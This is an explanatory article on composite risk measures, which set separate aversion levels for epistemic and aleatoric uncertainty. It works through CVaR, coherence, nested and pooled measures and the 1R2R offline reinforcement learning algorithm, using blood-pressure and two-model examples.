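# Composite risk measures and the choice of separate aversion levels for epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

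## The two kinds of uncertainty and how risk is measured

A risk measure turns a distribution of possible outcomes into a single number, so that a decision-maker can rank options with uncertain results. The idea was developed in finance and is now also used in engineering, control and machine learning. A composite risk measure has two settings, one for aversion to chance (aleatoric uncertainty) and one for aversion to not knowing which description of the world is correct (epistemic uncertainty).

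A doctor is choosing between two drugs for high blood pressure (the figures are invented). Thousands of patients have taken the familiar drug, which lowers pressure by 10 points on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points from patient to patient. Only a handful have tried the new drug, and their results fit an average reduction of either 7 or 13 points equally well. In both cases, the standard deviation from patient to patient is 4 points.

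A designer of software to advise this doctor may want to treat the two sources of doubt differently. In a hospital with thousands of patients, good and bad individual responses can average out, but if the new drug is the weak one, it is weak for every patient. That is a reason to be stricter about ignorance than about chance. A research hospital might instead be stricter about chance, because it learns by using the drug but still refuses to gamble with any one patient.

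### Chance and ignorance

Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness in outcomes that would remain even if we knew the true model. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which model is right, and more data can reduce it. The familiar drug has almost only aleatoric uncertainty, while the new drug has both kinds.

A Bayesian decision-maker represents epistemic uncertainty as a belief, which is a probability distribution over the plausible models, given the data. The doctor's belief about the new drug puts probability one half on each account. *A Bayesian Composite Risk Approach for Stochastic Optimal Control* (Ma, Chen and Xu, 2024) describes the usual procedure, in which the decision-maker starts with a prior distribution over the unknown parameters and updates it with Bayes' rule as observations arrive, and the distribution concentrates on the true value.

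Exact updating is rarely feasible for large neural networks, so practitioners often train several models on the same task, called an ensemble, and use their disagreement as a proxy for epistemic uncertainty. *One Risk to Rule Them All* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) uses an ensemble of equally weighted neural networks, each of which predicts a normal distribution over what happens next. The width of each distribution represents aleatoric uncertainty, and the spread of the means across networks represents epistemic uncertainty.

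The law of total variance makes the split exact. For an outcome Z and an unknown model M,

Var(Z) = E[Var(Z | M)] + Var(E[Z | M]).

The first term is the average variance within the models, and the second is the variance of the models' averages. For the new drug, the variance within each account is 4² = 16. The two averages, 7 and 13, each lie 3 points from their midpoint of 10, so the variance between accounts is 3² = 9. The total is 25, so the standard deviation is 5, the same as for the familiar drug. Measured by total variance, the two drugs are therefore equally risky, even though a large trial would remove the new drug's between-account variance, leaving 16, and no trial would reduce the familiar drug's variance.

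For predictions over categories, researchers more often measure uncertainty with entropy than with variance. Entropy splits in a parallel way: the entropy of the averaged prediction equals the average entropy of the individual models' predictions plus a term for the models' disagreement. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) derives both splits from one identity, in which squared error yields variance and logarithmic loss yields entropy. Variance is the more natural choice for what follows because rewards are numbers.

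### Where the line between them falls

The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can depend on the model. A coin toss is the standard example of pure chance, but *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that anyone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than chance. A richer model can find structure in what another model treats as noise, a point that *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) traces to the literature on engineering reliability.

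An experiment by Alamri and colleagues shows how easily the usual criterion can mislead. They trained neural networks of different widths on a classification problem whose true probabilities they knew. Even with 20,000 training examples, the predictions of networks with only one or two hidden units had more uncertainty than the true probabilities. The criterion would class this excess as aleatoric because more data would not have removed it, but widening the network did.

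*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) concludes that two concepts are too few. Researchers use "aleatoric" for the noise in the training data, the noise in the test data and the average spread within the models, and these can differ. The average spread is only an estimate, sometimes a poor one, of the uncertainty that would remain with unlimited data. Sale and co-authors replied in 2026, in a paper that Alamri and colleagues summarise, that the distinction holds as long as one states the modelling setup it depends on. That seems enough for choosing levels of aversion, provided one lists the candidate models first.

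More data does not always reduce epistemic uncertainty. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) constructs a case in which it doesn't. In medical terms, suppose that every trial patient was an adult, that adult responses carry no information about children, and that the next patient is a child. Data from a million more adults would not reduce the doctor's uncertainty, but data from a single child could settle the matter. Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data removes and a part that only data from elsewhere removes. A learner limited to an existing log of data may face a good deal of the second part.

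An ensemble's disagreement also does not always track the epistemic uncertainty it is meant to represent. Young trained eight-member ensembles on a small problem where the true epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.368 nats (a unit of information). The ensembles' estimate fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end, because every member converged on the same hedged prediction. This collapse happens when there is one best predictor and all members find it. Ensembles trained on a single fixed dataset are closer to another case Young analyses, linear models with more parameters than data points. In that case, disagreement depends on the scale of the random starting weights and can be far too large or far too small. These are toy problems, and practical ensembles lie somewhere between the two, but they are reason enough not to treat disagreement as a direct measurement of epistemic uncertainty.

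### Scoring a distribution

"Risk" has no settled meaning in machine learning. Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, mapped 72 papers on safe reinforcement learning and found no general definition of it. The mathematical notion of a risk measure is narrower and clearer. It is a function ρ that maps a random reward Z to a real number ρ(Z). From here on, outcomes are rewards, so higher is better, and a more risk-averse measure returns a lower number. The plain average is the risk-neutral measure.

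Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the most common averse measure. At level α it is the average of the worst share α of outcomes. For ten equally likely falls in blood pressure of 1, 3, 6, 8, 9, 11, 12, 14, 17 and 19 points, CVaR at level 1 is the plain average, 10. At level 0.5 it is the average of the worst five, 5.4, and at level 0.2 the average of the worst two, 2. A smaller α means more aversion. An older measure, value at risk, gives only the cut-off, here 3 points for the worst fifth. If the unluckiest patient's pressure rose by 19 points instead of falling by 1, the cut-off would stay at 3, but CVaR at level 0.2 would drop from 2 to −8. *Calculating CVaR and bPOE for Common Probability Distributions* (Norton, Khokhlov and Uryasev, 2018) lists this sensitivity to the size of rare bad outcomes among CVaR's advantages, and dates the measure to work by Rockafellar and Uryasev in 2000.

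That work came a year after Artzner and co-authors had proposed a set of conditions for a sensible risk measure. Measures that satisfy all four are coherent. Restated for rewards, the conditions are:

- If one option pays at least as much as another in every possible case, its score is at least as high. Without this, a measure could recommend an option that is never better and sometimes worse.
- Adding a guaranteed amount to an option raises its score by that amount. The score is then in the same units as the reward and reads as a sure equivalent.
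- A blend of two options scores at least as well as the corresponding blend of their scores. Spreading one's bets should never count as a fault.
- Doubling every reward doubles the score, so that the ranking does not depend on the unit of measurement.

CVaR meets all four conditions, but value at risk fails the third. The popular measure "mean minus one standard deviation" fails the first. For example, a free lottery ticket that pays 100 with probability one tenth has mean 10 and standard deviation 30, so it scores −20, while having no ticket scores 0.

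Coherent measures also have a second description, known as the dual form, which Rigter and colleagues use to build their algorithm. Every coherent measure equals the lowest average reward obtainable by reweighting the probabilities within some permitted set. For CVaR the permitted set is simple:

CVaR_α(Z) = min E[ξZ], over weights ξ with 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/α and E[ξ] = 1.

CVaR is the average under the worst reweighting in which no outcome's probability grows by more than a factor of 1/α. With ten equally likely patients and α = 0.2, each probability can grow at most fivefold, from 0.1 to 0.5, so the worst reweighting puts all the probability on the two lowest results.

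The dual form also handles discrete distributions, such as a belief over two models. If we consider only the new drug's average effect, it is 7 or 13 with equal probability. At level 0.8, the probability of 7 can rise from 0.5 to 0.625, so the score is 0.625 × 7 + 0.375 × 13 = 9.25. At level 0.5, it can rise to 1, so the score is 7. Greater aversion leaves the score at 7 because that is the lowest possible average effect.

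Rigter and colleagues also test the Wang measure, which replaces the cumulative distribution F of the reward with a distorted version, g(F(z)), and takes the mean of the distorted distribution. The distortion is g(τ) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ) + η), where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard normal and a larger η means more aversion. Unlike CVaR, which gives no weight to outcomes above its cut-off, the Wang measure gives some weight to every outcome and shifts weight gradually towards the bad ones. The name can be ambiguous, because Ma and colleagues list a different formula of Wang's, the proportional hazards transform, which raises probabilities to a power.

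### The normal case, and papers that count differently

For a normally distributed reward CVaR has a closed form:

CVaR_α = mean − k(α) × standard deviation, with k(α) = φ(Φ⁻¹(α))/α,

where φ is the standard normal density. The derivation takes one line. The average of a standard normal variable over its worst share α is the integral of xφ(x) up to the cut-off Φ⁻¹(α), divided by α, and since the derivative of φ(x) is −xφ(x), that integral is −φ(Φ⁻¹(α)). The factor k(α) is the number of standard deviations that the measure subtracts.

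| Level α | Penalty factor k(α) | CVaR for mean 10, standard deviation 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.195 | 9.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.798 | 6.0 |
| 0.1 | 1.755 | 1.2 |

The factor grows without limit as α approaches zero. For normally distributed rewards, the Wang measure has the same form as CVaR because its distortion shifts the distribution down by η standard deviations, so η = 1.755 gives the same score as CVaR at level 0.1. For skewed or heavy-tailed rewards, the two measures give different scores and the table no longer applies.

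Published formulas often look different because their authors use different conventions. Norton and colleagues measure losses, where higher is worse, and their α marks where the bad tail begins, so their level 0.9 is level 0.1 here. *Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2015) uses the same convention and finds that a loss spread evenly between 0 and 100 has a 90 per cent CVaR of 95. For a reward spread evenly over that range, CVaR at level 0.1 is 5. Both figures are averages over the worst 10 per cent of outcomes. Ma and colleagues also measure losses, but their α is the share of outcomes in the bad tail, and they call the measure average value at risk. Copying an aversion level from one paper into another without checking the convention can turn extreme caution into near indifference to risk.

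### Decisions learned from logged data

Much of the machine-learning work on these measures concerns sequences of decisions. The standard model is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving between states under each action, and a reward for each step. In an HIV treatment task that Rigter and colleagues use, the state records six concentrations of cells and viruses, the action sets the doses of two drugs, and the drugs' effectiveness varies at random from step to step. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability distribution over actions, to every state. Methods usually apply the risk measure to the total reward over an episode, with later rewards discounted, but some apply it at each step.

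Reinforcement learning normally finds a good policy by trial and error. When trials are dangerous or expensive, offline reinforcement learning uses a fixed log of past data instead. Each entry contains a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state. Model-based methods fit a model of the environment to the log, then optimise a policy on simulated experience.

The central difficulty is distributional shift. The new policy may reach states and actions that the log does not cover, where the fitted model can be badly wrong. Optimisation makes this worse because it favours actions whose value the model overestimates. In a one-step example by Rigter and colleagues, the action with the highest estimated value was 1, outside the range of the data, while the best action within the data was 0.4. Aversion to epistemic uncertainty therefore has a second use in offline learning. If the predictions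 of an ensemble's members differ most where the log has no data, penalising those differences keeps the policy close to the states and actions the log covers.

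## What a composite risk measure is

A composite risk measure scores an option in two stages, each with its own level of aversion. The calculation has four steps:

1. Pick one of the plausible models and suppose that it is true.
2. Apply a risk measure to the outcomes this model predicts. The result is the option's inner risk under that model, and the aversion setting used here is the inner level, α_A.
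3. Do the same for every other plausible model. Because nobody knows which model is true, the inner risk is itself a random number, with probabilities given by the belief.
4. Apply another risk measure to that random number. Its aversion setting is the outer level, α_E.

With CVaR at both stages, and M for the unknown model, the score is

CVaR_{α_E}( CVaR_{α_A}(Z | M) ).

The inner CVaR runs over outcomes with the model held fixed, and the outer CVaR runs over models.

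The two blood-pressure drugs, which total variance could not distinguish, show what this adds. Suppose that patients' responses follow a normal distribution and that the doctor sets the inner level at 0.5. The new drug then has an inner score of 3.8 if its average effect is 7 points and 9.8 if it is 13. At an outer level of 1, its overall score is the average of these, 6.8. The score falls to 6.1 at an outer level of 0.8 and to 3.8 at 0.5. The familiar drug has only one model, so it scores 6.0 at every outer level. A doctor who is neutral about ignorance should prefer the new drug, and one who is strongly averse to it should prefer the familiar drug.

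### Where the idea came from

Researchers had already composed risk measures for decisions over several periods. *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (2011) examines measures they had built by composing a one-period measure with itself, with an average or with a worst case. The stages in these measures are points in time. In *A Composite Risk Measure Framework for Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2015), Qian, Wang and Wen instead used one stage for chance and the other for ignorance of the true distribution. Qian and colleagues published the framework in a journal in 2019.

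They wanted to unify several methods that operations researchers had developed separately. Stochastic programming, which they trace to Dantzig in 1955, assumes the distribution of outcomes is known and, in its basic form, optimises the average outcome. Robust optimisation, which they trace to Soyster in 1973, uses no probabilities and optimises the worst outcome in a chosen set. Distributionally robust optimisation lies between the two. The decision-maker chooses a set of distributions and optimises the average outcome under the worst of them.

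According to Qian and colleagues, researchers had applied risk measures to outcomes, but not to the average outcome as it varies from one possible distribution to another, and had made little use of Bayesian beliefs about which distribution is right. The composite framework fills both gaps by using the belief, updated on the data, as the probability distribution for the outer stage.

### Familiar criteria as special cases

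Different choices for the two stages recover the older methods and produce some new ones. Restated for rewards, the main combinations are:

| Outer measure (over models) | Inner measure: average | Inner measure: CVaR | Inner measure: worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Average reward under the averaged model | Average of the models' CVaRs | Average of the models' worst outcomes |
| CVaR | CVaR of the models' averages | Nested CVaR | CVaR of the models' worst outcomes |
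| Worst case | Distributionally robust optimisation | Worst-case CVaR | Robust optimisation |

Whether a possible loss comes from epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty matters everywhere in the table except in two corners. In one, the measure averages over outcomes within each model and then over models. This gives the same number as averaging once over the mixture of all the models, so a risk-neutral decision-maker does not need two stages. In the other, the measure takes the worst outcome under the worst model, which is the worst outcome that any model allows.

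Later work uses several of these combinations. Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes*, apply an outer CVaR to the expected cost under each model. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) is also risk-neutral toward chance. It computes the expected return for every possible set of transition probabilities, then applies a risk measure across those expected returns. *Learning to Adapt Control Barrier Functions Under Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (2025) uses worst-case CVaR to keep a controlled system within safe limits. Each member of an ensemble predicts a normal distribution for a danger score, and the method computes the CVaR of each prediction. It accepts a controller setting only if the highest CVaR is below a threshold.

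An outer measure computed from a belief can be less conservative than a worst case over a set of models at the same level of confidence. In distributionally robust optimisation, the designer fixes in advance a set that contains the true distribution with, say, 95 per cent probability, and judges every decision by the worst member of that set. Qian and colleagues instead use the average reward that a decision reaches or exceeds with 95 per cent probability under the belief. Their composite criterion ignores the worst 5 per cent of models for each decision, and these can differ between decisions because a model that is bad for one portfolio may be good for another. In 1,000 trials with random pairs of stocks, the composite criterion gave the higher guaranteed return every time, but by only 0.07 per cent on average.

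Their test on market data was less decisive. They built portfolios from four randomly chosen stocks and recomputed them daily for 300 days in 2010 and 2011:

| Criterion | Average daily return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR of the models' averages | 0.096% | 1.34% |
| Nested CVaR | 0.087% | 1.17% |
| Distributionally robust | 0.088% | 1.19% |
| Single stock with the best recent average | 0.078% | 2.17% |

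As expected, adding aversion to chance lowered both the return and its variability. But nested CVaR performed almost exactly like the older distributionally robust method, and Qian and colleagues caution against drawing general conclusions. At this point, the framework's flexibility was a stronger argument for it than its results.

### Later definitions, and look-alikes

*SENTINEL* (Eriksson, Basu and colleagues, 2021; presented at a conference in 2022) brought the composite measure into reinforcement learning. Eriksson and colleagues describe the measure as new and do not cite Qian and colleagues, but the construction is the same as theirs. The models are Markov decision processes, the outcome is the total discounted reward, and an ensemble of neural networks represents the belief. The paper treats each risk measure as a distortion of probabilities, like the Wang measure. One function distorts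 the distribution of rewards within each model, and another distorts the belief. The two functions can be of different types, so a designer could use CVaR for chance and the Wang measure for ignorance.

Ma and colleagues credit Qian's framework and call their version a Bayesian composite risk measure. They extend it to decisions over many steps, where the belief changes as observations arrive. They also allow a wider choice of risk measures at each stage, including value at risk, which is not coherent.

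One of their examples shows why the outer stage should use a belief. A stock rises on two of five days. The best single estimate of its chance of rising is 0.4, but a stock with a chance of 0.5 would produce the same record almost as often (with probability 0.31, against 0.35), so five days are too few to justify treating 0.4 as the true chance. Taking the worst case over a range, such as 0.3 to 0.6, ignores that the data fit some values in the range better than others. If every chance from 0 to 1 was equally plausible beforehand, Bayes' rule gives a belief that peaks at 0.4 but spreads widely on both sides, and an outer risk measure can use that whole distribution.

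The stages of this nested formula can cover different kinds of uncertainty in different models, so one has to check what each stage covers before reading the two levels as attitudes to chance and to ignorance. In *Risk-averse Decision Making with Contextual Information* (2025), the outer stage covers aleatoric uncertainty, in the form of random circumstances that vary from one decision to the next. In *A Composite Bayesian Risk–Distributionally Robust Optimization Model for Stochastic Programming*, Chen and Xu (2026) put ignorance into both stages. They assume a belief about the centre and shape of a distribution, but too little information to form one about how heavy its tails are. The inner stage therefore takes the worst average over a set of possible tails, and the outer stage applies a risk measure using the belief about centre and shape.

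A composite measure evaluates a decision after the data have been observed, using the belief they support. Besbes and Rieger (2026), in *How Risky Is Your Data-Driven Policy?*, evaluate a learning procedure before it receives any data, so the risk includes drawing an unrepresentative sample. A retailer who sets next year's orders from last year's sales has to judge both the procedure and the order it produces, but only the composite measure scores a particular order given the sales figures the retailer has.

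### Why the composition stays coherent

If both stages use coherent measures, the composite measure is coherent too. Eriksson and colleagues prove this by checking each condition for coherence.

If option X yields at least as much reward as option Y in every case, the inner measure scores X at least as high as Y under each model, and the outer measure then gives X a final score at least as high as Y's. Adding a guaranteed reward to an option raises its inner score by that amount under every model, and so raises its final score by the same amount. Doubling all rewards doubles every inner score and therefore the final score.

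Blending two options takes one more step. Write ρ_A for the inner measure, ρ_E for the outer measure and λ for the share of X in the blend. Then

ρ_E(ρ_A(λX + (1−λ)Y)) ≥ ρ_E(λρ_A(X) + (1−λ)ρ_A(Y)) ≥ λρ_E(ρ_A(X)) + (1−λ)ρ_E(ρ_A(Y)).

The first inequality holds because the inner measure satisfies the blending condition within each model, and the outer measure never gives a higher score to something that is lower under every model. The second inequality is the blending condition for the outer measure. Eriksson and colleagues state this condition in the form used for losses, although their CVaR averages the lowest returns. For rewards, the inequality is reversed, as it is here, and the rest of the proof is the same.

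The theorem does not cover every combination they try. They count standard deviation among the coherent measures, but it is not coherent, because adding a guaranteed payment leaves it unchanged. "Mean minus one standard deviation" is not coherent either, as the lottery ticket showed. If either stage uses one of these measures, the theorem does not guarantee that the composite is coherent.

Qian and colleagues had already proved a version of the blending result, because it makes decisions easier to compute. If losses are convex in the decision and both risk measures are convex, the whole problem is convex, so any local optimum is a global one. Value at risk is not convex, which is one reason they replace it with CVaR in the outer stage. Solving the problem can still take a lot of computing. With 50 stocks and 5,000 sampled models, their solver took 0.33 seconds on average when the inner measure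 was a plain average, but 29 seconds with CVaR at both stages. They used a closed formula for the inner CVaR. Without one, the program must also simulate many outcomes within every sampled model.

Coherence also gives the composite measure a dual form, which Eriksson and colleagues use in a later proof. For nested CVaR, the score is the lowest average reward obtainable by reweighting the models and the outcomes within each model. The probability of each model can grow by a factor of up to 1/α_E, and the probability of each outcome within a model by up to 1/α_A. The weight of a bad outcome under a bad model can therefore grow by a factor of up to 1/(α_A α_E).

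### A worked example with two models

Suppose that two models are equally plausible. Under model 1, an option returns a disastrous −10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. Under model 2, it always returns −3, a moderate loss.

| Inner level α_A | Outer level α_E | Inner score, model 1 | Inner score, model 2 | Composite score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −3 | −2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −2 | −3 | −2.5 |
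| 1 | 0.5 | −1 | −3 | −3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −2 | −3 | −3 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | −10 | −3 | −10 |

With both levels at 1, the composite score is the plain average: −1 under model 1, −3 under model 2, and −2 overall.

Lowering the inner level to 0.5 changes only model 1's score. The worst half of its outcomes consists of the disaster, with probability 0.1, and zeros, with probability 0.4, so their average is −10 × 0.1/0.5 = −2. Model 2 involves no chance, so its score is −3 at every inner level. The average of the two scores is −2.5.

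If the decision-maker is instead neutral about chance and sets the outer level at 0.5, the inner scores are again −1 and −3. The worst half of the belief is model 2 alone, so the composite score is −3. The composite score is also −3 when both levels are 0.5. Aversion to chance lowers model 1's score from −1 to −2, but model 2 still scores lower and alone determines the result.

At an inner level of 0.1, the worst tenth of model 1's outcomes consists only of the disaster, so its inner score drops to −10. Model 1 is now the worse model, so the outer CVaR at 0.5 puts all the weight on it. In the dual form, the disaster starts with a probability of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The outer stage can double this and the inner stage can multiply it by ten, bringing it to 1.

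The designer therefore sets the two levels separately, but the effect of one depends on the other. For inner levels of 0.1 or more, model 1's inner score is −1/α_A, which equals −3 at an inner level of one third. With the outer level at 0.5, changing the inner level has no effect above one third and a large effect below it. A designer who tried only inner levels of 1 and 0.5 might wrongly conclude that the inner level is irrelevant.

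### The normal case

The two levels separate cleanly when everything is normal. Suppose that under each model the reward is normal with an unknown mean μ and a known standard deviation σ_A, the same for all models. Suppose also that the belief about μ is normal with mean m and standard deviation σ_E. The inner CVaR under a given model is

μ − k(α_A)σ_A.

The term subtracted is the same for every model, so across the belief the inner score is again normal, with mean m − k(α_A)σ_A and standard deviation σ_E. Applying the formula for a normal CVaR once more gives

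composite score = m − k(α_A)σ_A − k(α_E)σ_E.

The inner level controls the penalty for aleatoric uncertainty, and the outer level controls the penalty for epistemic uncertainty. If the belief about the new drug were normal, with mean 10 and standard deviation 3, instead of split between 7 and 13, the score with an inner level of 0.5 and an outer level of 0.1 would be 10 − 0.798 × 4 − 1.755 × 3, or about 1.5.

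The clean separation depends on σ_A being the same for all models. If the models also disagree about the amount of noise, the inner score varies for two reasons, and its variance across models is

Var(μ) + k(α_A)² Var(σ_A) − 2k(α_A) Cov(μ, σ_A).

The inner level then also affects the outer penalty. If the models with low means are also the noisy ones, the covariance is negative and the outer penalty grows.

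More data shrink only one of the two penalties. Ma and colleagues give the update rule for a normal belief, in which each observation adds 1/σ_A² to 1/σ_E². For the new drug, starting from σ_E = 3 and σ_A = 4, the penalties change as follows:

| Further patients observed | σ_E | Outer penalty at α_E = 0.1 | Inner penalty at α_A = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 5.3 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 1.17 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
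| 100 | 0.40 | 0.7 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.2 | 3.2 |

With many observations, σ_E is close to σ_A divided by the square root of their number, so halving the outer penalty takes about four times the data. The mean m also moves towards the drug's true average effect. Ma and colleagues note that as the belief concentrates on the true parameter, the composite risk converges to the inner risk under the true model. The outer level then no longer affects the score, but the inner level matters as much as before. This convergence requires the true model to be among the candidates and the data to be informative about it, so records of adult patients would not remove the penalty for treating a child.

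### What a small ensemble can express

The outer penalty has an upper limit when the belief is an ensemble with a few members, but not when it is a normal distribution. With five equally weighted members, each has a probability of 0.2. At an outer level of 0.2, CVaR can raise the worst member's probability fivefold, to 1, so the score is that member's score. Any lower level gives the same score because there is no worse member to shift weight to. The two-model example reached this limit at an outer level of 0.5.

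It is possible to work out how averse the worst of five members is. If the members' inner scores are independent draws from a normal belief, the lowest of five lies 1.16 standard deviations below the mean on average. The penalty factor k(α) takes that value at a level of about 0.3. A designer who sets the outer level at 0.05 with a five-member ensemble therefore gets, on average, the caution of 0.3. The same calculation for other sizes gives:

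| Ensemble members | Average penalty from the worst member | Equivalent outer level for a normal belief |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ_E | 0.65 |
| 4 | 1.03σ_E | 0.37 |
| 5 | 1.16σ_E | 0.30 |
| 10 | 1.54σ_E | 0.15 |
| 20 | 1.87σ_E | 0.08 |
| 100 | 2.51σ_E | 0.02 |

An ensemble needs 16 members before the worst one gives, on average, the penalty that a level of 0.1 implies for a normal belief. The lowest of five draws also has a standard deviation of about 0.67σ_E, so two five-member ensembles trained in the same way on the same data could apply considerably different penalties. Real members may not even resemble independent draws from the belief, as in Young's collapsed ensembles.

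Eriksson and colleagues use four networks, with CVaR at 0.25 in their main comparisons. If the networks had equal weights, this would be the worst-member rule, with an average penalty of 1.03σ_E, compared with 1.27σ_E for a normal belief at the same level. Their algorithm weights the networks unequally, so the worst network alone determines the score only when the outer level is no greater than that network's weight.

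Larger ensembles raise this limit but take longer to run. In a pole-balancing task, Eriksson and colleagues found that going from four networks to eight increased the running time of an experiment from about 4,300 seconds to 16,500. An alternative that needs less computation is to fit a normal distribution to the members' inner scores and subtract k(α_E) times its standard deviation from its mean. The outer level then has an effect over its full range, but any penalty beyond the worst member comes from the assumed shape of the tail, since no model in the ensemble predicts a result that bad.

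## One risk measure applied to both uncertainties together

A pooled risk measure averages the plausible models, weighted by the belief, into a single distribution of outcomes, then applies one risk measure with one aversion level, so it does not separate the two uncertainties. For the new blood-pressure drug, the pooled distribution is an even mixture of the two accounts. Pooled CVaR at level 0.5 is 5.95 for this drug and 6.01 for the familiar one, so the doctor would be almost indifferent. Under the composite measure with the same inner level, the new drug's score ranged from 6.8 to 3.8, depending on the outer level.

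*One Risk to Rule Them All* (Rigter and colleagues, NeurIPS 2023) presents 1R2R, an offline learning algorithm that applies one risk measure to both uncertainties together. The same three researchers had already pooled the two uncertainties in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which applies one CVaR to the total reward of an agent that updates its belief as it acts. In 1R2R the belief stays fixed, because an offline learner gets no new data.

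### The case for a single measure

Rigter and colleagues start from the intuition that a policy should avoid bad outcomes whatever their source. A patient whose blood pressure stays high is just as badly off whether the cause was bad luck or the doctor's ignorance.

There is also a practical reason to use one risk measure. An offline learner already needs some aversion to epistemic uncertainty to keep its policy near the logged data. Two earlier risk-averse methods, ORAAC and CODAC, handle this separately from aleatoric uncertainty. ORAAC keeps the policy close to the behaviour in the log, while CODAC, introduced in *Conservative Offline Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2021), lowers the estimated value of actions outside the data. Both then apply a risk measure to a learned distribution of total reward to account for aleatoric uncertainty. 1R2R uses the risk measure for both purposes.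 Where the log has no data, the ensemble members' predictions differ, so the pooled distribution is wide and a risk-averse measure gives it a low score.

The one-step example from the same paper shows both effects. Pooled CVaR at level 0.1 selects action −0.35. It rejects action 1, which lies outside the data, because the models disagree there. It also rejects 0.4, the action with the best average outcome within the data, because outcomes there are noisy.

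### How 1R2R works

The algorithm makes simulated experience pessimistic and then trains a policy on it in the usual way:

1. Train seven neural networks on the log and keep the five that best predict a held-out part of it. Each predicts a normal distribution over the next state and reward.
2. Start a short simulated run from a state in the log and let the current policy choose an action.
3. Draw ten possible next states from the pooled prediction of the five networks, and look up the estimated value of each.
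4. Shift probability towards the low-value states, draw one of the ten with the new probabilities, and add this step to the simulated data. Continue from there until the run ends.
5. Update the policy and the value estimates with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, taking half of each training batch from the log and half from the simulated data. Return to step 2.

Step 4 is the dual form of CVaR applied to ten equally likely states. At level 0.5, the five worst states each get a probability of one fifth and the others get none. At level 0.9, the mildest setting in the experiments, the best state gets a probability of zero and the other nine get one ninth each. The algorithm applies the level at every step, so even mild caution accumulates over a run.

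A state's weight depends on its value, not on which network predicted it. In the doctoral thesis *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, which contains an earlier version of the work, Rigter (2023) describes this as changing the belief and the transition probabilities jointly. Models that predict bad states gain influence because their predictions receive more weight. The algorithm therefore does not need to measure epistemic uncertainty separately, and its designer sets only one aversion level.

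Rigter and colleagues conclude that risk aversion alone is enough to prevent distributional shift, but their own tests suggest that the logged half of each batch matters too. On each of six datasets from a simulated walking robot, removing the logged data lowered the score on the worst tenth of runs, in one case from 46.0 to 1.8. Logged data was not enough by itself either, since versions of the algorithm that used it without risk aversion often failed to train.

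### The penalty in the normal case

For normal distributions, the effect of pooling has a simple formula. Suppose, as in the previous section, that the reward has standard deviation σ_A within each model and that the models' means have standard deviation σ_E around m. Drawing a model and then an outcome adds two independent normal errors, so the pooled distribution is normal with variance σ_A² + σ_E². Its CVaR is

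pooled score = m − k(α)√(σ_A² + σ_E²).

Rigter and colleagues prove a version of this for the value of the next state. They assume the value changes linearly with the state at rate K, so the penalty is multiplied by |K|. More uncertainty of either kind lowers the score.

### What the experiments found

Rigter and colleagues first ran tests on twelve datasets from D4RL, a standard collection of logs from simulated robots. The datasets cover three robots, whose environments have no randomness, so the tests show only whether risk aversion keeps a policy near its data. A random policy scores about 0 and an expert one about 100. Each reported score is an average over five training runs.

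The CVaR version of 1R2R averaged 67.8 across the twelve datasets, compared with 61.3 for CODAC and 24.5 for ORAAC. RAMBO, an earlier algorithm by the same researchers, averaged 68.9. It trains its environment model to be pessimistic outside the data but is risk-neutral towards aleatoric uncertainty. Removing risk aversion from 1R2R made training diverge on three of the datasets and lowered the score on one hopping-robot dataset from 92.9 to 55.3. It made little difference on others, including most of the running-robot datasets.

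The next two tasks are random, and the objective is CVaR at level 0.1 of the total reward, so each score is an average over the worst tenth of episodes. In the first, the agent must exchange 100 units of one currency for another before a deadline. The exchange rate starts near 1 and drifts randomly towards 1.5, so waiting pays on average but sometimes ends in a forced sale at a poor rate. In the second, the HIV treatment task, the policy sets drug doses every 20 days for 1,000 days.

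| Method | Currency: worst tenth | Currency: average | HIV: worst tenth | HIV: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1R2R with CVaR | 64.0 | 78.8 | 53.9 | 73.5 |
| 1R2R without risk aversion | 31.4 | 99.7 | 41.2 | 56.7 |
| 1R2R with a single model | 61.3 | 80.1 | 47.3 | 64.3 |
| CODAC | 67.6 | 74.0 | 26.7 | 59.9 |
| RAMBO | 28.7 | 99.6 | 52.5 | 73.3 |

In currency exchange, risk aversion doubled the score in bad episodes and lowered the average by about a fifth. Nearly all of this effect came from aversion to aleatoric uncertainty. A single model has no disagreement to penalise, yet it scored 61.3 against the ensemble's 64.0, a difference within the variation between training runs. RAMBO, which addresses only epistemic uncertainty, did badly. CODAC did better than 1R2R on the target objective. In the thesis version of this experiment, Rigter also lowered the CVaR level from 0.9 to 0.7 to 0.5,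 and each step reduced both the number of very poor episodes and the average score.

In the HIV results, by contrast, aversion to ignorance seems to matter more. RAMBO nearly matched 1R2R in the worst tenth of episodes without any aversion to chance, while the version of 1R2R with a single model did worse, although its results varied widely between runs. One mechanism did well on both tasks, which is a point in favour of pooling, but Rigter and colleagues chose its level of aversion separately for each task by trying policies in the real environment.

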